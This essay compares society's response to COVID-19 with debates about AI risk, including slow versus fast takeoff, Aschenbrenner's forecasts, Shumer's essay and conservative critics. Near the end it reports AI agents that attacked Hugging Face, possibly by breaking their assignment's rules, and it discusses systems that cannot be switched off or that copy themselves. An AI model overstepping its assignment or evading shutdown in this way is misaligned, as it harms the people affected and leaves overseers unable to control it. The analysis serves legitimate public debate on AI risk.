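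Bachelot told Le Monde that she had found herself without a single supporter, and that politicians concluded it was "riskier to do too much than too little". France's stock of surgical masks then fell from 1 billion in 2010 to 117 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Qu'est-ce que c'est que ce pays infantilisé*. Fear of another scandal was one reason, but the Irish Times reports that the state also passed responsibility for some masks to hospitals with tight budgets, and destroyed about 600 million that had expired.

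Bachelot had an interest in blaming her critics, and some of their criticism was fair. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Faut-il vraiment applaudir Roselyne Bachelot* calls the attacks on her exaggerated but the vaccine purchases excessive, and notes that Poland's health minister saved millions of euros by refusing to buy in bulk. The mask purchases deserve a separate judgement because masks keep for years and work against many diseases, whereas the vaccine was useful against only one.

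Barnett was too pessimistic about what happens after a real disaster. By the spring of 2020, people in France had filed 32 lawsuits over the handling of the pandemic, and Bachelot was back in government that July as culture minister. Tufekci's reputation rose. In South Korea, the public had attacked officials for responding slowly to MERS, and in 2020 those officials moved quickly. Officials seem to fear the kind of mistake that last got their colleagues into trouble, which was doing too much in France and too little in South Korea.

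### How many alarms are false

Hansen and Tickner wrote their review for the European Environment Agency because critics of precaution often claim that it leads to needless regulation. They collected 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment from books, articles, websites and interviews, and checked each against the scientific evidence. They counted an alarm as false only if it had led a regulator to act and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67 to 95 per cent, that the danger was not real.

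Only four of the 88 passed: the 1976 vaccination programme, American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on treating food with radiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, including acid rain. For another third, scientists had not settled whether the danger was real. The rest were mostly alarms that no regulator had acted on, claims that ignored part of the risk, or remedies that carried risks of their own.

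Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their review shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it does not show that only 4 or 5 per cent of alarms are false. Nobody has a complete list of warnings from which to calculate that percentage, and most failed warnings are probably forgotten. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. But the claim surely counts for someone deciding whether to believe the next warning, since it was false and many parents acted on it by leaving their children unvaccinated.

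Even so, about a third of these alarms were right, although people had listed them because they thought the alarms were false. A one-in-three chance that an alarm is right easily justifies a precaution as cheap as buying a bag of rice.

### Too much, once permission came

Other critics think the larger mistake came after March 2020. In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue that governments adopted sweeping restrictions without weighing the harm they could cause, and against the advice in earlier plans. A 2019 WHO report on pandemic flu, for example, had found that the evidence for most such measures was weak. Macedo and Lee also compared American states and found no sign that those with stricter or longer restrictions had fewer COVID-19 deaths before vaccines arrived.

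Macedo and Lee think that experts and journalists shut out dissent. In October 2020, three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the vulnerable while everyone else returned to normal life. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, called them "fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asked for a "devastating" published rebuttal. If Macedo and Lee are right, social permission had reversed by that autumn, and experts now risked looking foolish if they questioned restrictions, as they had in February if they called for them.

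Critics of the book reply that the comparison between states is a poor test. The virus reached New York early and killed thousands of people before restrictions could work, and states with bad outbreaks had more reason to keep their rules. People in states with few rules also stayed home by choice, as Goolsbee and Syverson found, so similar death rates do not show that keeping apart was useless. Critics also point to countries such as South Korea and New Zealand, which contained the virus early and had far fewer deaths. Many epidemiologists rejected the Great Barrington Declaration because they saw no practical way to shield the old and sick while the virus spread among the people around them.

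Macedo and Lee have a stronger argument about costs. Collins himself said in 2023 that public health officials had attached "infinite value" to saving a life and "zero value" to disrupting people's lives. If *L* is infinite, every closure is justified, however small the danger and however long the closure lasts. Many American schools did not fully reopen until 2021, long after it was clear that children were at low risk, though their teachers and grandparents were not. But this objection applies to how long some restrictions lasted, not to buying masks or expanding testing in February, so someone can consistently believe that governments started too late and then went on too long.

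### Whether delay made harsh measures likelier

Delay can also make restrictions last longer. Suppose infections double every three days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it. Waiting a week multiplies infections by about five, and bringing them back down takes about 33 more days of lockdown. If infections had been doubling every five days, it would take about 20. Delay lengthens the lockdown in this way only if the government waits for infections to fall to a given level before reopening. Many governments did, because contact tracers can keep up with a few dozen new cases a day but not with thousands.

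Taiwan and South Korea, which built up border checks or testing early, avoided national lockdowns. The British inquiry thought that earlier voluntary measures might have let Britain avoid one too. New Zealand also acted early, but it did so by imposing one of the world's strictest lockdowns in late March 2020, before anyone there had died of the virus. It began to relax the lockdown after less than five weeks and had lifted nearly all domestic restrictions by early June, but its border stayed closed to most foreigners until 2022.

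A late start did not force every government into a lockdown. Sweden never ordered its people to stay at home, though by the summer of 2020 its death rate was about ten times Norway's. Britain and New York could in theory have made the same choice in late March, but with infections doubling every few days and hospitals filling up, few leaders were willing to try it.

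## How the comparison is used in arguments about AI risk

People were treating the outbreak as evidence about other catastrophes before most of the West had taken any precautions. In late February 2020, as share prices fell, Matthew Barnett started a LessWrong thread about people who were still telling everyone not to worry. Barnett had once assumed that people panic by default when a disaster approaches. Now the default seemed to be for "high status people" to tell everyone not to act like those who were panicking, which made Barnett more pessimistic about how humanity would handle future dangers. A commenter quoted Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms and added that smoke was now coming from under the door, and that people did not want "to be the first one to cause a scene".

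Yudkowsky had written his essay about AI, but the virus let readers see how his theory applied to a danger they could confirm or rule out within weeks. Wei Dai offered a less flattering account in the same thread. In Dai's account, people who learn about a virus raise the alarm partly to show that they are well informed. Experts then say there is no need to panic, partly to set themselves apart from the crowd, and people on forums like LessWrong contradict the experts to look even smarter. If Dai was right, raising the alarm earned people respect in some circles, even though it invited ridicule in others.

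Another commenter objected that predicting a disaster is easier than knowing what to do about it. Barnett replied that if people ignored a month's warning of a meteor, that would be bad news about humanity even if nobody yet knew how to deflect it. Barnett first gave a 15 to 20 per cent chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year, then cut it to about 5 per cent after more research. Barnett also calculated that a death rate of 2 to 3 per cent could mean 60 to 160 million deaths. Sixty million is about twelve times the toll that Metaculus settled on for 2020, so someone who was right to raise the alarm could still be very wrong about the size of the danger.

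### Krakovna's argument and Shah's replies

People who worry about AI disagree about how quickly it will become very powerful. In a slow takeoff, this happens over years, with visible steps on the way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even the four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 per cent a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), roughly six times the recent rate.

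In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, pointed out that the pandemic had offered the same three advantages that make a slow AI takeoff sound safer, and that most institutions had made little use of them. In a slow takeoff, governments could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) notes that the lessons of SARS did not carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month to stock protective equipment and build up testing, and most did neither, though these were cheap precautions against a danger experts had described for years. In March people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu", and they looked prudent while those who wanted early action seemed to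 be overreacting.

She expected the same with AI, since people could keep dismissing each advance as not real AI until it was too late. She concluded that without better institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, agreed that the response to the virus had been poor but doubted that it was a good guide to AI. He first argued that the pandemic had brought many new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas the causes of misbehaviour in AI systems would change little as the systems grew more powerful. A LessWrong member who posts as Raemon answered that governments had failed at simple problems that everybody already understood. Shah conceded the point and edited his comment to say so.

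Shah also noted that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. This was too slow for a virus, but he expected institutions to have years to act in a slow takeoff. Britain fits his estimate almost exactly, since SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January and Johnson announced the lockdown 61 days later.

But two months may be a poor measure of how long institutions need to decide. British ministers spent most of the 61 days expecting little to happen, and acted when infections were growing fast and Italian hospitals were overflowing. If the outbreak in Lombardy had come to light a month later, much of Europe would probably have acted a month later too. The delay therefore reflects how long the harm took to become obvious more than how long the decision took. Extra years would help with AI only if something in those years persuaded people to use them.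 Shah acknowledged part of this difficulty, noting that AI might never produce a crisis that forces quick decisions.

Shah's better reason for optimism was that developers can fix a dangerous AI system before they release it, using what they learned from the failures of weaker ones, while governments facing a new virus can only limit the damage once it is spreading. He thought the fair comparison was with what governments did before anyone had heard of COVID-19, and he was unsure whether they had neglected anything worth its cost. Krakovna replied that people can prevent pandemics too, by limiting contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah accepted that this makes pandemics rarer, but thought nobody could rule them out.

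South Korea's experience supports Shah on this point. After failing against MERS, it made specific changes to its laws, and these worked against the much larger COVID-19 outbreak. France drew the opposite lesson from swine flu and let its mask stockpile run down. If AI follows the same pattern, a small accident could lead to better safeguards or weaker ones, depending on whether the public blames officials for doing too little or too much.

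Barnett also joined this discussion and thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus had arrived suddenly in a world that was not paying attention to it. Barnett expected AI to be doing a lot of important work already before it became dangerous, so its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna agreed that the effects would be obvious but doubted that people would draw the right conclusion. She wrote that if every home had a robot, some people would take the risks of AI more seriously, while others would say that their robot was not trying to take over the world.

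The pandemic did not change many minds about the size of the danger from AI. Dai asked whether it had, noting that prominent researchers had usually put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 to 10 per cent. Krakovna said the response to the virus had changed her view only slightly. Estimates of the risk varied widely and depended on many things besides how competent health ministries were. Another commenter, after thinking for a minute, put the chance that AI would end civilisation at about 75 per cent. Shah thought institutions worked well enough to keep the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80 per cent, and probably below 50, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if making it safe proved impossible.

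### Second thoughts

After the Omicron variant appeared, Krakovna reviewed her post and stood by it. Britain had delayed its lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", and Canada and Britain had banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she believed governments had generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones. By the same reasoning, a run of minor AI accidents could prepare governments for a major one only if the major one resembled them.

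A calmer LessWrong post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, drew on the pandemic as a whole. It argued that the middle outcome usually happens, so people should largely ignore the best and worst cases, settle for partial fixes and accept that those most worried about AI were probably too worried. It was less reassuring about general AI itself, which it said would, like the virus, stay with us once it existed, "even after millions are dead".

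A reader replied that the median outcome is not reassuring if it is also the worst one. The reader described two sets of possible futures. In the first, most futures are partly good or partly bad. In the second, which the reader thought closer to the truth, uncontrolled AI kills everyone or does something worse in 97 per cent of futures. The reader's argument is stronger. COVID-19 killed a small percentage of the people it infected because of the virus's biology and the care patients received, not because crises tend towards the middle. Anyone using the median has to estimate the whole range of outcomes first, and the pandemic provides no evidence about that range for AI.

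### Aschenbrenner's late but dramatic response

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the same weeks of 2020 when he predicted that governments would act on AI. In *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), he recalls his "utter despair" in late February and early March, when it seemed clear to him that hospitals would soon be overwhelmed, almost nobody took it seriously, and all he could do was "buy masks and short the market". Within a few weeks, the United States had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than a tenth of annual GDP. He writes that the response was "late, crude, blunt", but it came, and he expected the next few years in AI to "feel similar".

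He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running a project to build AI far beyond human abilities. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to pay trillions for chips and power. His other precedent was the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, an official committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began more than two years later.

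Aschenbrenner had some standing to make the comparison. Aaronson, who had worked with him at OpenAI, wrote in a blog post also called *Situational Awareness* that Aschenbrenner foresaw the lockdowns before most people did and apparently made a lot of money from it. But as with Wei Dai's bet, people are more likely to hear about the traders who were right than about those who were wrong.

Krakovna and Aschenbrenner largely agree about the facts of 2020, but she took her lesson from the delay and he took his from the mobilisation that followed. Which matters more depends on whether a late response can still work. Aschenbrenner worried about this too, warning that if the government stepped in only at the very end, rivals would already have stolen the companies' secrets, including model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Leicht's *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* questioned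 the idea of a government wake-up moment on related grounds, since AI might go from matching people to far surpassing them before a slow government could react.

So far, Aschenbrenner's forecast has been more accurate about technology than about politics. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the predictions against events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the ones about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. But the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions in spending, and the government had loosened export controls. Dubach called this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. In September 2026 President Trump advertised posts for an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar", but he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, so this still falls well short of the government taking charge of it.

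### Shumer's February 2020

The comparison reached a much larger audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay that drew tens of millions of views. Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing tool, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when someone stockpiling toilet paper would have seemed to spend too much time in a strange corner of the internet. He thought readers were now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19.

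Shumer describes a lack of social permission in his own life. When friends and family asked about AI, he used to give "the polite, cocktail-party version" because he feared a frank answer would make him seem mad. He now tells them that AI has taken over the technical part of his job. He describes an app to the AI, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find the app finished. He expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years, and repeats a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear in that time.

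Shumer recommended mild precautions. He advised readers to pay $20 a month for a good AI model, spend an hour a day learning to use it, build up savings and be careful about new debt. Like Falkovich's month of beans, most of these are cheap, private and useful even if the forecast is wrong. Shumer also had something to gain, since a company that sells AI benefits when more people pay for it. His account of his own work may still be true, but his interest is a reason to want evidence from people without a financial stake.

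In a reply to Shumer, Chilson and Frazier (2026), technology policy specialists at the Abundance Institute, agreed that something big is happening in AI but wrote that he got nothing else right. They argued that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters would push legislators to restrict a tool that could be "the greatest democratizing event of all time". Their examples of AI's benefits include a father who used it to research his son's illness and get him the care that saved his life. They also thought much of the behaviour that Shumer's comparison brought to mind had been badly calibrated even for a real pandemic. Their proposals included tax credits for AI training and laws protecting people's right to use AI.

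Shumer's critics are right that his opening appeals to fear, though he later said he had not meant to scare anyone. They also accuse him of telling people to become "preppers rather than creators", but most of his advice was to use AI more. The two sides give similar advice on what an ordinary worker should do this week.

RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) made the sharper objection that Shumer's comparison includes no way for AI to do harm except by taking jobs. In February 2020 a worried person could say specifically that people would catch the virus, some would need oxygen, and hospitals would run out of beds. People can't check a warning about AI that goes no further than "something much bigger", but they can check predictions of job losses, which were Shumer's main subject.

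John Coogan, who presents the technology programme TBPN, had Shumer as a guest and published a reply, *AI Is Not Covid*, the same day. He disliked the comparison because infections follow a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. New infections arrive at the rate *r* × *I* × (1 − *I*/*K*), where *r* is the initial growth rate, *I* is the number of people who have caught the virus, and *K* is the most who ever will.

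The mathematics is correct but would not have helped anyone in early 2020, because while *I* is far below *K*, the term in brackets is almost 1 and the curve looks exponential. The United States had about 1,267 known cases on the day the NBA suspended its season. Even if the true number was a hundred times higher, only 0.04 per cent of the population would have been infected, so the flattening was a long way off. Nobody knows what *K* would be for AI, and Coogan himself thought growth could be enormous if the limit is energy.

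His point about uneven effects is more useful. Anyone could catch the virus, so it made sense to warn everyone, but a better coding tool changes little for teachers, or for surgeons, whose patients still want a human to operate. He expected bottlenecks throughout the economy, and time to adjust. One of his readers called AI "reverse COVID" because people who work with their hands or face to face were the most exposed to the virus but have the least to worry about from AI. This works as a reply to Shumer, who was writing about jobs. It doesn't answer Krakovna's argument, because a system that escaped human control would endanger surgeons too.

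### COVID-19 as a warning against panic

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on social media that AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm inside the industry and a struggle to turn that alarm into action. Conservative commentators soon also cited COVID-19, but as an example of what happens when people believe such warnings.

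Gary Bauer, a veteran conservative campaigner, asked in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) whether panic about AI was "this election year's COVID". He accepted that AI has dangers and that COVID was a serious disease. But he argued that Democrats had used the pandemic to shut down the economy and change voting rules before the 2020 election, and were now using AI and opposition to data centres in the same way before the midterms. He added that slowing down would only help China.

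Bauer wrongly claims that every Democratic governor "immediately" used the virus as an excuse to lock down. Andrew Cuomo of New York resisted the phrase "shelter-in-place" while his state's cases doubled every few days, and the Republican governor of Ohio ordered people to stay at home in the same week as Cuomo. A warning that comes before an election is also not necessarily false, although its timing is a fair reason to look at who is spreading it.

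In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) went further and suggested that somebody had planned the alarm in advance. He pointed out that a newspaper had its story ready before Coxon's post appeared and that Democrats already had bills written, but admitted that there was "no direct proof". People who want a warning noticed often prepare it together, as the Bay Area's health officers did in March 2020, when the virus was real. Strom's worry about motives is more reasonable, because large AI companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. That is a reason to discount their warnings a little, as with Peter Navarro's memos. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (Strom, 2026), published the same day, he accepted that cyberattacks, control of information and economic disruption were real dangers.

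In *AI Is COVID 2.0*, Shurk (November 2026) argued that emergencies are exactly when the Bill of Rights matters. He described COVID-19 as "a harsh flu", though even at a fatality rate of 0.5 per cent it was about five times as deadly as ordinary flu. His argument about rights doesn't depend on that mistake. As critics of the overreaction argue, officials in 2020 did track people's phones, publish their movements and keep some restrictions long after the case for them had weakened.

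Roger Bate made the most careful version of this argument in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, which the Brownstone Institute published in January, before the autumn's alarm. He wrote that when a state acts to prevent a catastrophe, it loses the feedback that normally corrects its mistakes. If the catastrophe doesn't come, officials can say that the measures worked. They can also pass the costs to other people and use security as a reason for secrecy. Proposals to restrain AI assume that regulators would resist these temptations, and Bate thought COVID-19 gave little reason to believe they would.

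This is a serious objection to some remedies but weak evidence about the danger. The objection can also support acting early. British ministers waited through February, then ordered a lockdown within a week of asking for voluntary measures. Someone who fears emergency powers might therefore prefer modest rules now, with limits and expiry dates that legislators have had time to debate, to whatever a frightened government would impose after a disaster. Bate could answer that rules made for a hypothetical danger tend to outlast it, which is why the expiry dates would matter.

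Lind's UnHerd article *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) argued that regulators should rely mainly on existing law, with changes where needed. Lind noted that Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had just said much the same from opposite political sides. In his view, AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so there is "no 'one' AI" for a single law to govern. Existing law would work well for a faulty medical device, but less well for an accident that left nobody alive to sue. It is also not always less restrictive than a new law. In Seattle, existing rules stopped Helen Chu's team from looking for the virus.

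Some sceptics cite the COVID-19 death toll as evidence that warnings are exaggerated. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists past predictions of disaster that failed. It includes a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and compares this with the 7 million people COVID-19 killed in three years. That figure includes only reported deaths. WHO estimated that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was much closer than this comparison suggests.

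The historian Rutger Bregman believed the sceptics for years, but wrote *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026) after comparing their record with that of the people he had thought crazy. One reviewer of 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron judged 25 wrong, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher with no job in the industry, predicted in 2021 that AI agents would be browsing the web by 2026. A good record is some evidence of reliability, but the superforecasters had one too, and they gave a 3 per cent chance to a COVID-19 case count that the world reached a month later. Forecasting what AI will be able to do is also a different skill from forecasting whether it will kill people.

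By this time, events had partly settled the disagreement between Barnett and Krakovna. AI's effects had become as obvious as Barnett expected. Bregman, for example, mentions more than 700 papers in which OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. But Krakovna was right that visible effects would not bring agreement, and Dai was right in predicting in 2020 that AI risk would become a political issue. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, wrote that experts put the chance of destruction at 10 per cent, and some as high as 25 per cent, yet people on the streets of London were quietly reading books. They may not have believed the experts, or they may have been as worried as he was and hidden it as well as he did. He could not have learned which by watching them, just as someone walking through London in February 2020 could not have learned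 whether calm people doubted the warnings about COVID-19 or were hiding their worry.

### How well the analogy holds

Both sides treat COVID-19 as a single lesson, but it resembles AI in some ways and not in others.

| Feature | The virus in early 2020 | AI in late 2026 | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | Infections doubled every three to five days | The length of task that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months | Confidence, if governments use the time |
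| Visible harm elsewhere first | Wuhan, then Lombardy | Smaller incidents that people interpret differently | Confidence about job losses, alarm about losing control |
| Agreement on the remedy | Keep people apart, test and trace | None | Alarm about inaction, and caution about hasty action |
| Who bears the cost of acting | Largely the places that the measures protected | Whoever slows down, while others share the benefit | Alarm |
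| Whether late action can work | Yes, at a high price | Probably for lost jobs, perhaps not for an uncontrolled system | Depends on the danger |

AI capabilities are growing much more slowly than COVID-19 infections did in early 2020. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 110 days. At that rate, task length grows by less than 5 per cent during a week's delay, whereas infections multiplied by between 2.6 and 5. Infections that double every five days grow nearly 300-fold in the 41 days between WHO's January and March announcements. Task length would take about two and a half years to grow as much.

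This favours Shah, but governments usually regulate technology by passing laws, which takes longer than closing a school. If a law took three years to write and pass, task length would have time to double ten times, growing about 1,000-fold. METR put the best public models at tasks of up to 27 hours, or about three working days, so if the trend held, they would reach tasks of more than 13 working years before the law took effect. Nobody knows whether it will hold. An epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect, while AI may speed up by helping to build its successors. Bregman cites METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI. But task length measures ability, not harm, so a model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, whereas twice as many infections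 means roughly twice as many deaths.

Even visible harm was slow to persuade people in 2020. Sandra Zampa, a junior health minister in Italy, said that her country had watched China as though it were a "science fiction movie that had nothing to do with us", and that the rest of Europe then looked at Italy in the same way. What happened in Lombardy's hospitals eventually convinced people. Job losses from AI could persuade people in the same way, because programmers are feeling the effects before lawyers and teachers, and governments can watch what happens to the programmers.

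A loss of control over AI, by contrast, might have no small early version that everyone recognises. In the months before Coxon resigned, a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Oliver summarised the news coverage as saying that the agents had chosen to break the rules of their assignment. Strom wrote that they had done what they were told inside a faulty test environment. Both descriptions could be partly true. The disagreement fits Yudkowsky's prediction that warning signs would always be open to argument, and it supports the view that waiting for a clear sign is unsafe.

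The remedies differ even more. By mid-March 2020, a government that decided to act could copy its neighbours, most of which were adopting the same few measures. If a government decided tomorrow that AI was an emergency, it would find conflicting advice. Aschenbrenner recommends a race to build AI under military security, others call for a pause, and Lind recommends using existing laws. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon warned people without telling them what they were supposed to do. As Grace points out, an alarm cannot settle how much to do. Even if everyone lost their fear of looking foolish about AI, they would still disagree about what to do, and a government in a hurry could easily choose badly.

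The two cases also differ in whether those who bear the cost of acting are the ones who benefit. A household that stocked up in February spent $100 and got most of the benefit. A lockdown cost a country far more, but it mainly protected that country's own residents, even if neighbouring countries did nothing. A company that delays a powerful model loses customers to its rivals, and the world is hardly safer if one of them releases something similar a month later. Raemon anticipated this in 2020, expecting several companies to reach the same point at the same time, some as careful as New Zealand or Singapore had been with the virus and others not. In The Patriot Post, Bauer raises the same problem between countries, arguing that a pause would benefit Beijing. Social permission cannot solve it, because a manager willing to look alarmist still has a reason not to slow down alone. Solving it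 would take a binding agreement and a way to check that the others are keeping it.

The last feature is whether late action can still work. Lockdowns in late March 2020 came too late for thousands of people, but infections fell within weeks, and people who were still well benefited. A slow response to job losses could also work, because a government can start paying for retraining or unemployment benefits a year late, though families would suffer in the meantime. If people could not switch off a system, or if it could copy itself, there might be no late response that works. In the simplest example, a rival has already copied a model's weights, and Congress could not get them back even if it voted trillions of dollars for security in a single week, as it did for relief in 2020.
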